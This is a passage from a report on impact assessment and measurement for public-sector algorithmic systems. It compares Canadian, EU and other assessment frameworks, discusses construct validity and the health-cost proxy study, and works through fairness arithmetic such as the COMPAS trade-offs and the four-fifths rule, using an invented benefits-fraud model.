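Article 27 has no equivalent of Canada's levels. Under "specific risks of harm", the benefits office could write that the model wrongly flags 700 households a month and that some of them may miss their rent while payments are frozen. It could also write that some applicants may experience delays. Article 27 sets no level of harm at which the office must drop the model, and the office does not need the authority's approval before using it.

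Much therefore depends on who writes the answers. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *FRA report calls for effective fundamental rights assessment of high-risk AI* draws on interviews with providers, deployers and experts, and concludes that many people working with high-risk AI do not know how to assess or reduce these risks systematically. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, asked the Commission to require that assessors have relevant expertise or at least get help. It also asked for benchmarks based on human rights standards. The ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, states that the assessment must inform the decision to deploy and not merely justify it afterwards, which a blank text box can't ensure.

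### Should the answers be added up?

The main objection to Canada's design is that adding up the points lets good answers in one area offset serious harm in another. In the scoring table, the impact questions are worth 52 of the 169 points, so a system with the worst possible impact answers and no other points would score 31% and be placed in Level II. No real system would score zero in the other areas, but the same problem appears in less extreme hypothetical cases. A simple program that cuts off disability payments might get 48 points for impact and 32 for everything else, a total of 80, or 47%. A document-sorting tool that draws on many databases might get 20 for impact and 70 for everything else, a total of 90, or 53%. Only the sorting tool would need the deputy head's approval.

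The mitigation deduction adds to the problem because many of the questions behind it are about whether the department has a process, has documented it or has made it public. A department with excellent records can therefore earn the deduction for a harmful system, whether or not its safeguards work. The deduction moves a system with a raw score of 149, or 88% of the maximum, from Level IV to Level III, so it no longer needs the Treasury Board's approval.

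Officials have a reasonable answer to the general complaint about scores. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports Dawn Hall of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat as saying that scoring ties how strict the requirements are to the level of risk. A department can tell early in a project whether it will need an outside expert or a minister's signature, and departments that give the same answers get the same duties. Outsiders can also check the arithmetic. Under the EU's descriptive design, one office might describe frozen rent money as a grave risk and another as a delay, and neither description would trigger extra duties.

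This is a good reason to use levels, but not to add all the scores together. Several newer tools rate risks so that a low risk to one right can't offset a high risk to another. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers a method for EU-funded research projects, though it is not official EU guidance. The method uses four levels of likelihood and severity for each right, with no numerical scores and no averaging across rights, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026). Catalonia's data protection authority released a free tool in October that also rates each affected right separately (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). The FRIAct method from MediaLaws (2025) scores risks numerically, based on severity and probability, but still produces a separate result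 for each right in the EU's Charter.

Canada could borrow from these and keep its levels. For example, a "very high impact" answer on rights, health or economic interests could put a system in at least Level III, whatever its total score. Duties would stay predictable, and the disability program would get its human decision-maker and senior approval. But more would depend on a single answer that the department chooses itself, which would give it a stronger reason to write "high" instead of "very high". The rule would only work if a reviewer checked that answer against evidence, including for systems in Level I.

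### Other designs

The Australian state of New South Wales has its agencies assess their own AI projects under its AI Assessment Framework. Project teams consider community benefit, fairness, privacy and security, transparency, and accountability, and rate each risk on a scale instead of giving the project a single total score. Riskier projects can go to a review committee. Asking explicitly about community benefit is useful for the fraud model because the office would have to weigh the money it saves against the trust it loses on the two estates.

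HUDERIA is an assessment method from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The Council's committee on AI adopted it in November 2024 as non-binding guidance. Assessors first analyse the context to decide whether a system needs a full assessment. They then involve the people it may affect, judge how serious, widespread, reversible and likely the harms are, and plan how to reduce them. They consider effects on democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights, so they can record harms that do not show up in any single benefits decision. The process takes far longer than a questionnaire, and the result does not trigger fixed duties.

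ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, helps an organisation set up an impact assessment process. It covers intended uses, foreseeable misuse, and effects on individuals, groups and society. It is guidance, so the organisation decides which impacts are acceptable.

All of these depend heavily on what an organisation reports about itself. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype designed for outsiders to use instead. An assessor first establishes who is responsible for what at each stage, from the first proposal to monitoring. The assessor then examines the data, models and test results, and interviews those involved, who can include managers, developers, staff who use the system and people it affects. A maturity matrix, a grid of good practices for each stage, helps the assessor rate both the organisation's process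 and its results. The final report recommends improvements.

For the fraud model, the assessor could ask a case handler how often they disagree with a flag and then compare the answer with the case files, which a yes on a questionnaire doesn't allow. Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on a large firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about the prototype. They found early signs that it is usable and uncovers problems specific to a system. But the team applied its own prototype in both trials, and six interviews can't show that other assessors would find the same problems. Interviews and document reviews also take more time than most offices would give to a form.

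The table compares these instruments. It includes a list of reassessment triggers from the Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H*, part of a framework for AI in the US justice system.

| Instrument | Purpose | Bias | Community effects | Monitoring | Evidence or assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's questionnaire | Reasons, alternatives, expected performance | Proxies, training data, results by group | Worst-affected client groups; consultation | Is there a process to detect changes? | Mostly assurances with explanations; peer review from Level II |
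| EU Article 27 | Process, duration and frequency of use | Part of the specific risks of harm | Groups likely to be affected | Update when listed information changes | Written description, sent to the authority |
| New South Wales | Expected benefits | Risks to fairness | Community benefit and harm | Ongoing performance and fairness | Self-assessment; committee for riskier projects |
| HUDERIA | Context and intended use | Risks to equality | Democracy, rule of law, affected people's views | Repeated review | Reasoned judgement, with outside views |
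| ISO/IEC 42005 | Intended use and foreseeable misuse | Data, model and unfair effects | Groups and society | Review and update | Internal documentation |
| Kim and colleagues' prototype | The original case for the system | Data, models and test results | Interviews can include affected communities | Rated as a stage of its own | Evidence, gathered by an outsider |
| Council on Criminal Justice's triggers | New uses or populations | Signs of bias or disparate impact | Changes in the human rights environment | Yearly, and after listed events | Evidence of a problem triggers a new assessment |

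### When to assess again

An assessment describes a system at one moment, so each organisation needs a rule for when to repeat it. In Canada, departments must review their assessments on a schedule they choose and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for Levels III and IV. In the EU, a deployer must update its assessment when it considers that any of the information Article 27 requires has changed or is out of date.

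The Council on Criminal Justice is more specific. It recommends reassessing substantial-risk systems every year and carrying out a new, full assessment immediately after any of five events:

- an update changes the system's core functions, its learning process or its decision logic;
- an organisation applies it to new uses or new populations;
- there is evidence of unexpected behaviour, systematic errors or declining performance;
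- somebody identifies bias, disparate impacts or constitutional problems;
- relevant laws, policies or the human rights environment change.

If the new assessment puts the system in a higher risk category, the stricter requirements apply at once. If it puts the system in the prohibited category, the agency must stop using it.

When the benefits office simplified its application form, the model's precision roughly halved. Canada's rule about changes would probably not have required a new assessment, because the model's functions and scope had not changed. The Council's rule on declining performance would have required one, but only if someone had measured the precision. The Council also makes the vendor responsible for the new assessment, and the vendor may never see the office's figures and has little reason to look for problems. The Council therefore advises agencies to agree on reassessment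 triggers and access to data with the vendor, and to write monitoring duties into the contract where appropriate.

A yearly reassessment doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem, but it is slow to catch one. If the form changed halfway between two assessments, the model would wrongly flag more than 4,300 applications before the second assessment.

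## Measurement theory: whether a system is fit for its purpose

Departments usually support their answers about performance in these questionnaires with a test result. Suppose the firm behind the invented fraud model improves it until it sorts 99% of the applications in a test file correctly. That would show that the model reproduces the file's labels, the "wrong" or "right" that somebody recorded for each application. Whether the office should use the model also depends on what the labels mean, where the applications came from and what the office does when the model flags an application.

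### From the aim to the effect on people

The office wants to pay people what the rules allow. A model needs something more specific to predict, so the firm chooses to predict whether an application would lead to an overpayment. This covers only part of the office's aim, because a model that predicts overpayments will not identify people who claim too little.

The firm can't look up which old applications were wrong, so it uses case handlers' records as its labels. Suppose 5% of applications were wrong in every part of the city, but handlers checked 40% of applications from the two housing estates and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 estate applications, 50 were wrong and handlers found 20. Out of 9,000 others, 450 were wrong and handlers found 45. If the firm labels every unchecked application as right, the records show an error rate of 2% on the estates and 0.5% elsewhere. A model trained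 on these labels would rate estate applications as four times as risky as the others, and it would do well on any test that used the same labels.

The label can also cover too much. Suppose the office wants to catch fraud. Of the 500 wrong applications in a month, 100 are deliberate lies and 400 are honest mistakes. The original model flags 300 wrong applications. If 280 of those are mistakes, it catches only 20 of the 100 lies, while a lottery that picked 1,000 applications would catch about 10. The model is then six times as good as a lottery at finding wrong applications but only twice as good at finding fraud, and no test against the "wrong" label would show this gap.

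The test data may come from another city, or from before the office changed its form. The result then applies to that city or to the old form, and the model may do worse in use, as happened with one hospital model.

Even a correct prediction can lead to a bad decision. After the model flags an application, the office must decide whether to phone the applicant, ask for a payslip or freeze the payments, and the test result doesn't show which is best. If most errors come from one confusing question about a partner's income, a five-minute phone call might be enough to fix each one.

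A test also doesn't measure what happens to the household afterwards. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025), a working paper, argues for treating such a system as an intervention instead of an isolated prediction task. For the benefits office, this would mean comparing what happens to applicants with and without the model, including how many get the right amount and how many miss rent payments.

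### Reliability and validity

Under Map 2.3 of its framework, NIST asks organisations to document how they have considered construct validation, which means checking that a measure captures what it is meant to capture. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) sets out how to do this with methods from the social sciences. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. People infer it from what they can observe, and every such inference rests on assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms researchers call algorithmic unfairness come from a mismatch between the construct and the measure used in its place.

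A measurement is reliable if it comes out the same when someone repeats it, and valid if it is right. It can be written as x = t + b + e, where t is the true value, b is a systematic error that is the same every time, and e is a random error that averages zero. Averaging many measurements shrinks e but leaves b unchanged. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, also links random error to reliability and systematic error to validity.

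Systematic error can also differ between groups. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, but men did so more often and by larger amounts. Collecting more profiles would not have corrected these errors.

One of their examples of poor reliability is a model that rated a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Another example is Britain's Universal Credit system, which added up the wages a claimant received during a rolling one-month period. Human Rights Watch found that someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and would get a lower benefit. The developers could have caught this before launch by moving the start of the period and checking whether the measured income stayed the same.

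Systems built on language models need similar checks, because they can answer the same question differently each time. In a comment to NIST, researchers at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, reported evidence that accuracy alone is not enough to describe how an AI system behaves.

A reliable measure can still be wrong every time. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects and treat it as a matter of degree, so an assessor has to argue for it rather than tick a box. The checks in the right-hand column apply their questions to the invented fraud score.

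| Aspect | Question | A check on the fraud score |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Case handlers read some of the highest- and lowest-scoring applications |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Does "wrong" include honest mistakes? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | Compare scores with full investigations of a random sample |
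| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something else as well? | Among correct applications, do people who write the language poorly score higher? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that played no part in building it? | Do high scorers more often turn out to have undeclared income in later tax records? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what people have good reason to believe about the construct? | Do scores fall when the office rewords a confusing question? |
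| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Do eligible residents stop applying? |

Predictive validity is easy to confuse with test accuracy. Test accuracy measures how well the model predicts, for new cases, the label the firm trained it on. If that label is a poor measure of fraud, the model can get an excellent test score and still fail to predict anything else that should be associated with fraud.

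Convergent validity can mislead if the other measure has the same flaw. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. It would probably agree with other tools that rely on arrests, even though all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest and count false arrests. A second fraud model trained on the office's old files would agree with the first for the same reason.

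Jacobs and Wallach include consequential validity because they want to know whether anyone should use a measurement in a particular setting, and correctness alone doesn't settle that. For example, a correct standing height is a poor basis for placing a kitchen counter if the cook uses a wheelchair. The term does stretch the everyday meaning of "validity", since what a builder does with a measurement doesn't make the tape measure wrong.

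### Health-care costs as a stand-in for illness

A well-known case of a bad proxy comes from US health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that health systems used to find patients with complex needs. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

The scores helped decide who got a place in a programme with extra nursing and primary care appointments. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for enrolment, and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs and outputs and the patients' later records, which outside researchers rarely get. Using data from 2013 to 2015, they compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients with each patient's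 later health and costs. To measure health, they counted active chronic conditions and looked at test results such as blood pressure and blood sugar.

At the cut-off for automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The algorithm did not use race. It was built to predict medical costs, and its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost $35,541 on average for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty-related barriers to care, distrust of the health system and doctors' own biases. Accurate cost predictions therefore understated how ill Black patients were, and an assessor who tested the algorithm only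 against actual costs would have passed it.

To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The share of Black patients in the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new algorithms in the same way, changing only the label, and tested them on patients they had held back. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3%.

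| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the group that gets help. All three labels sound reasonable, however, and a purchaser who looked only at the column on costs would choose the first.

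Human review did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of the patients the programme enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score level. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each level would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. With a label that combined predicted health and predicted costs, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer and the researchers were still working on a better version when the study came out, so the study's figures describe the product as it was then.

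The number of recorded conditions is also a proxy, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients saw doctors less often, the count probably understated their illness, and the real gap was larger. More seriously, none of these labels measures benefit. Health systems wanted to enrol the patients whom the programme would help most, and assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs. But some very ill patients may gain little from extra appointments. Obermeyer and colleagues found a much better label for need, but they did not test whether the patients with the greatest needs benefit most.

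### Should some systems fail at this point?

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that deployed AI systems often do not work, and that scholars, journalists and policymakers tend to debate the ethics of a system without first asking whether it works. They used a set of case studies to classify the ways systems fail. Their argument implies that an assessment should establish whether a system works before examining whether its errors are fairly distributed. If the fraud model finds no more fraud than random selection would, the office should not use it, even if its false flags could be spread evenly across the city.

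Case studies can show that such failures happen, but they are weak evidence of how often. AI has also improved greatly since 2022, and systems now do many things well that earlier ones did badly. These improvements help less when the fault lies in the label, the outcome a model is trained to predict. A stronger model in Obermeyer and colleagues' hospital would have predicted costs more accurately and still passed over the sicker patients.

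Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object to the whole category of systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures in order to make decisions about them, such as COMPAS. They argue, among other things, that good predictions may not lead to good decisions, that training data rarely match the setting where a system is used, and that social outcomes are hard to predict with any method. They consider such flaws hard to fix with technology and would treat every use as "illegitimate by default" unless the developer shows how it avoids them. In the 2024 version, after reviewing 387 reports, articles and other items, they conclude that this kind of system fails on its own terms.

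Predictions about people can also cause the outcomes they predict. If a job centre gives less help to people who a model predicts will stay unemployed, more of them will stay unemployed, and the model will look accurate.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to the fraud model, which estimates whether an application is wrong now. A case handler can check that before the office decides anything. The objection would fully apply to a model that predicted who would commit fraud next year, because nobody could check the prediction before acting on it.

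The main reply is that a model should be compared with what people already do. Judges who decide on bail and case handlers who pick files to check are also making predictions. They may be inconsistent, and they seldom leave records that would let anyone calculate their error rates. If the model were banned, people would still make those predictions. The health-care study also counts against the idea that such flaws are hard to fix, since a new label removed most of the measured bias while doctors' judgement removed very little.

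This reply is right about the comparison, but it doesn't show whether the software or the case handlers would do better. Software also applies the same mistake to everyone, whereas a bad case handler affects only the files they handle. An organisation that relies on this reply should have to run the comparison.

The benefits office could compare the model with case handlers and random selection in a three-month trial. It would split incoming applications at random into three equal groups and check a tenth of each, which would keep its workload at about 1,000 checks a month. The model would choose which files to check in the first group, experienced case handlers would choose in the second after reading the forms, and the office would choose at random in the third. The staff doing the checks would not know how each file had been chosen. The office would also check a random sample of the remaining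 files and record how long each household waited for its money. If handlers will see the model's scores in practice, the trial needs a fourth group in which they see the scores when choosing files.

Suppose 30% of the applications the model picks turn out to be wrong, compared with 24% of those the handlers pick. After one month, with about 333 checks for each method, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 13 percentage points, so the handlers may be just as good. After three months it runs from about 2 to 10 points, and the office can be fairly confident that the model is better at finding wrong applications.

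Using the model may still be a bad idea. With V again as the value of a caught error and H as the harm of a needless investigation, the net benefit of 1,000 checks is 300V − 700H with the model and 240V − 760H with the handlers. If H is half of V, the net benefit is −50V with the model and −140V with the handlers. The model does less damage than the handlers it replaces, but the office would do better to check fewer files or to find a gentler kind of check.

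The baseline should also include options that don't use prediction. The office's simplified form prevented 300 errors a month, as many as the model had been finding, without an investigation.

### Questions that a system can fail

An assessor could ask the office the following questions. The thresholds are invented, and the precision and sensitivity figures are the ones the office chose earlier.

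| Question | Evidence | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the label record what the office wants to know? | Two handlers separately re-read 200 old files and note mistakes, lies and underpayments | They disagree with the label in more than 20 files |
| Is the model better than working without AI? | The three-month trial, plus an estimate of what a simpler form would achieve | The confidence interval for its lead over handlers includes zero, or a simpler form would do as well |
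| Does it work here? | This year's applications to this office, including a random sample of unflagged ones | Precision below 25% or sensitivity below 50% |
| What does each type of error cost? | The average overpayment, and interviews with wrongly flagged households about rent and debt | Precision below H / (V + H) |
| Are people better off? | Correct payments, delays and withdrawn claims, with and without the model | More eligible people withdraw their claims with the model than without it |

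The last column matters most, and the office has to fill it in before it sees any results. If it can't name a result that would stop the project, the official who decides whether to go ahead under NIST's Manage 1.1 will learn little from the test. The question about costs is likely to be the hardest to answer, because the office has to ask people it has just wrongly investigated.

### NIST's draft method for building tests

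NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft published on 7 August, offers organisations a way to build tests from their own objectives. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation tests its system through a set of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks". UMBC's *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework* (2026), a university notice, describes Blocks as targeted measurement domains. For the fraud model, one Block might be hardship among wrongly flagged households.

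The method has four stages, which Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists by name. The benefits office might go through them like this:

1. Articulate and organise: the office writes down what it needs to find out, for example whether the model catches more wrong applications than case handlers do without causing more missed rent.
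2. Define and construct: it decides what to measure and how. It might choose the three-month trial as an Event and a follow-up survey of households as a Tool.
3. Apply and measure: it runs the trial and the survey and collects the data.
4. Synthesise and interrogate: it works out which conclusions the data support. If only 40 wrongly flagged households answered the survey, the office still knows little about hardship, however good the model's precision was.

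According to Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, the draft also warns about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being good once people target it. NIST therefore recommends several complementary kinds of evaluation and stresses real-world testing, so that organisations don't rely on benchmarks alone.

It is right to start with the objective. A hospital that first wrote down "find the patients whom this programme would help most" would have had to explain why it then measured costs. Marks also welcomes the absence of a standard list of tests, but worries that compliance departments will turn the method into another checklist.

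But because this flexibility lets organisations set their own objectives, an office whose only stated objective was to recover overpayments could complete all four stages without asking about rent. NIST does describe the purpose of such testing as meeting goals "while minimizing negative impacts", but the office would decide which impacts to look for. The comment period ended on 6 October 2026, but NIST could still fix this in the final version by having organisations invite the people their systems affect to add objectives in the first stage. Residents of the two estates would probably make avoiding frozen payments one of their main objectives.

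## The arithmetic of bias between groups

The invented benefits office splits its monthly table by group to see whether the fraud model burdens one group more than the other. Group A made 8,000 of the 10,000 applications and group B made 2,000. The groups could be native-born applicants and immigrants, or any other two the office wants to compare.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 8,000 | 2,000 |
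| Wrong applications | 320 | 180 |
| Base rate | 4% | 9% |
| Flagged | 640 | 360 |
| Flagged and wrong | 192 | 108 |
| Flagged but right | 448 | 252 |
| Precision | 30% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 5.8% | 13.8% |

The firm behind the model can truthfully report that a flag is equally reliable in both groups and that the model finds the same share of wrong applications in each. But people with correct applications are 2.4 times as likely to be investigated in group B as in group A. Group B submits a fifth of the applications but receives 252 of the 700 false flags, or 36%.

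The office limits each group's false positive rate to 1.25 times the overall rate, or 9.2%, so the model fails. It would have passed if the office had required equal precision instead.

### Why the false positive rates differ

Let n be the number of applications in a group, p its base rate, s the sensitivity and q the precision.

1. The group has n × p wrong applications, and the model flags n × p × s of them.
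2. For every correct flag there are (1 − q) / q false ones. At a precision of 30%, that means seven false flags for every three correct ones.
3. The group therefore gets n × p × s × (1 − q) / q false flags.
4. It has n × (1 − p) right applications. Dividing the false flags by this number gives the false positive rate:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − q) / q × s

The last two factors are the same for both groups, and their product is 1.4. The first factor is 0.04 / 0.96 for group A and 0.09 / 0.91 for group B, and multiplying each by 1.4 gives 5.8% and 13.8%. A larger share of group B's applications are wrong, so a larger share are correctly flagged, and false flags rise in proportion to correct ones.

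### The COMPAS dispute

This formula comes from an argument about COMPAS, the reoffending score used in US courts. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups.

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that both sides could be right. Using ProPublica's data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants in Broward County, Florida, she confirmed that at the disputed cut-offs, precision was about equal for the two groups but error rates differed. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. Even if precision and sensitivity were equal, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about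 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also identified a larger share of Black reoffenders than of White ones, which widened the gap.

Her general result is that a tool with the same precision in two groups with different base rates can't also have the same false positive rate and the same sensitivity in both. The formula allows only trivial exceptions, such as a tool that produces no false positives.

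Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that state a probability, without any cut-off. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 30%, about 30% really have the property the tool looks for.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the property get the same average score in both groups.
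- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have it get the same average score in both groups.

A scoring method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even coming close to meeting all three requires nearly perfect predictions or nearly equal base rates. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to case handlers as much as to software.

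Neither result means that every gap is unavoidable, or that a gap of any size is acceptable. Suppose a much better model had a precision of 90% and the same sensitivity of 60%. Group B's false positive rate would still be 2.4 times group A's, but the rates would fall to about 0.7% and 0.3%. The model would wrongly flag about 33 households a month instead of 700, an improvement that the ratio alone would not show.

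Differences in criminal history didn't fully explain the COMPAS gap either. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and severity of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues warn in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) that adjusting for a variable that acts as a proxy for the protected group can mask a disparity. For example, if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a count of prior offences already contains some of that bias, and adjusting for it can hide part of the disparity.

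### What the office could make equal

Chouldechova describes three ways to tune a tool when base rates differ between groups, each of which gives up one kind of equality. The fraud model already follows one of them. Its precision and sensitivity are equal across groups, but its false positive rates differ.

The office could keep precision at 30% in both groups and bring group B's false positive rate down to 5.8%. By the formula, group B's sensitivity would then have to fall from 60% to about 25%, so the model would find about 45 of the group's 180 wrong applications instead of 108. Chouldechova found a similar drop in sensitivity for COMPAS, which would have had to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders.

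The office could instead accept unequal precision, which she thinks may be preferable in some cases. With a false positive rate of 5.8% and a sensitivity of 60% in both groups, precision would be 30% in group A and 50% in group B. The office could move towards equal rates by setting a higher cut-off for group B, but that would also let more wrong applications through. Equalising both rates without losing sensitivity would usually take better information about group B's applications.

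A bad way for the office to equalize the rates would be to investigate another 615 group A households whose applications are in order, which would raise group A's false positive rate to 13.8%. The gap would disappear, but nobody in group B would be better off.

Separate cut-offs also carry a legal risk. In EU law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably, on a protected ground, than another person in a comparable situation, and only exceptions written into the law can permit it. If the cut-off depended on ethnicity, an applicant in group A could complain that the office investigated them over a score for which it would not have investigated someone in group B.

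### The four-fifths rule

US employment regulators use a simpler test, the four-fifths rule, which does not take errors into account. It comes from guidelines that federal agencies adopted on 25 August 1978, according to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC's) *Questions & Answers*. Under the rule, regulators compare the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group with the highest group's rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Regulators generally treat a rate below 80% of the highest as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection procedure puts the group at a substantial disadvantage. New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools also uses ratios of this kind.

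The fraud model passes or fails depending on which outcome the office counts:

| Outcome | Group A | Group B | Lower rate divided by higher | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 92% | 82% | 0.89 | Passes |
| Flagged | 8% | 18% | 0.44 | Fails |

Regulators wrote the four-fifths rule for hiring, where being selected is good for the person. The closest equivalent here is not being flagged for a check, so a vendor could defend comparing the shares of people who aren't flagged, which is the version that passes. But that version is too easy to pass when most people get the good outcome. If the model flagged nobody in group A and 20% of group B, the ratio would be 0.8, which still passes. The rule is much stricter when the good outcome is rare. An employer that hires 2% of one group and 1.5% of another has a ratio of 0.75 and fails.

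The version that fails has a different fault, which is that a perfect model would also have a ratio of 0.44. Such a model would flag every wrong application and no right ones, so it would flag 4% of group A and 9% of group B without wrongly investigating anyone.

An assessor should therefore report the rates, their ratio and their difference, rather than only a pass or fail. The rule is most useful as a quick first check on hiring, where an employer rarely finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done.

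### Choosing a measure from the harm

Since no model can be equal on everything here, the office has to decide which inequality does the most damage.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Compare it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 8% | 18% | Selection itself is the benefit or burden, as with job interviews |
| False positive rate | 5.8% | 13.8% | A wrong flag hurts, as when the office freezes rent money |
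| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% | Being missed hurts, as when a patient needs extra care |
| Precision | 30% | 30% | Staff rely on a flag to mean the same thing for everyone |
| Share of unflagged applications that are wrong | 1.7% | 4.4% | People treat the absence of a flag as proof that all is well |

Grazioso and colleagues give the example of an illness that is more common in one sex. Doctors don't want a test to diagnose it equally often in men and women. They care more about whether the test misses sick people of either sex and whether a positive result means the same for both.

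For the fraud model, the false positive rate matters most if the office freezes payments. Chouldechova calculated that if everyone with a high-risk score gets the same extra penalty, the gap in average penalty between the groups, among people who did nothing wrong, equals the gap in false positive rates times that penalty. If each flag freezes payments for 28 days, applicants whose forms are in order have their payments frozen for an average of 1.6 days in group A and 3.9 days in group B. If each flag leads to a phone call instead, the same gap in rates hardly matters.

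The best argument for equal precision is that it treats equal risks equally. A flagged application has a 30% chance of being wrong in either group, so the case handler has no reason to treat the groups differently. But this assumes that a needless check does the same harm in both groups. Checks are worthwhile only if precision is at least H / (V + H), where H is the harm of a needless check and V is the value of a caught error. If H is a third of V in group A, the minimum is 25%. If H is half of V in group B because people there have smaller savings, the minimum is 33%. At 30% precision, the checks are then worthwhile in group A but do more harm than good in group B.

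The office can also reduce the difference in base rates that creates the conflict. The impossibility results take those rates as given, but the office writes its own forms, and changing a form can change the rates. Suppose many of group B's errors come from a badly translated question about a partner's income, and a better translation cuts the group's base rate from 9% to 4%. A model with the same precision and sensitivity in both groups would then have a false positive rate of 5.8% in both.

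None of these measures settles whether the office has broken the law. Grazioso and colleagues explain that in EU law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. A statistical gap doesn't prove indirect discrimination, but it can create a presumption of it, and the office would then have to prove that it had not breached the principle of equal treatment.

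### When the labels are biased

All of these figures depend on the office knowing which applications are wrong. If it relies on old case files for this, a biased model can look fair.

Suppose two groups, C and D, each send in 1,000 applications, and 50 from each group are wrong. Case handlers have looked more closely at group D, so the files record 40 of its wrong applications but 20 of group C's. The model flags 40 applications from group C and 80 from group D, and 30 of the flagged applications in each group really are wrong.

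| | Group C, in the files | Group D, in the files | Group C, in truth | Group D, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Flagged and wrong | 12 of 40 | 24 of 80 | 30 of 40 | 30 of 80 |
| Precision | 30% | 30% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 2.9% | 5.8% | 1.1% | 5.3% |

The true base rates are the same, and the model wrongly flags five times as many people in group D. In the files, however, precision and sensitivity are equal and group D has a higher base rate, which seems to explain its higher false positive rate. The office would have done the arithmetic correctly but mistaken real bias for an effect of base rates.

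Chouldechova raises the same problem with her own analysis. The COMPAS data record only those who were caught reoffending. In 2015, US police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from the other, a fairness test based on those records can be misleading. The benefits office can get better labels by drawing a random sample from each group and investigating every sampled application equally thoroughly.

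### Small and overlapping groups

Random samples become less informative as groups get smaller. Suppose the office has fully checked 100 right applications from disabled people, and the model had flagged 10 of them. The false positive rate is 10%, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 100)

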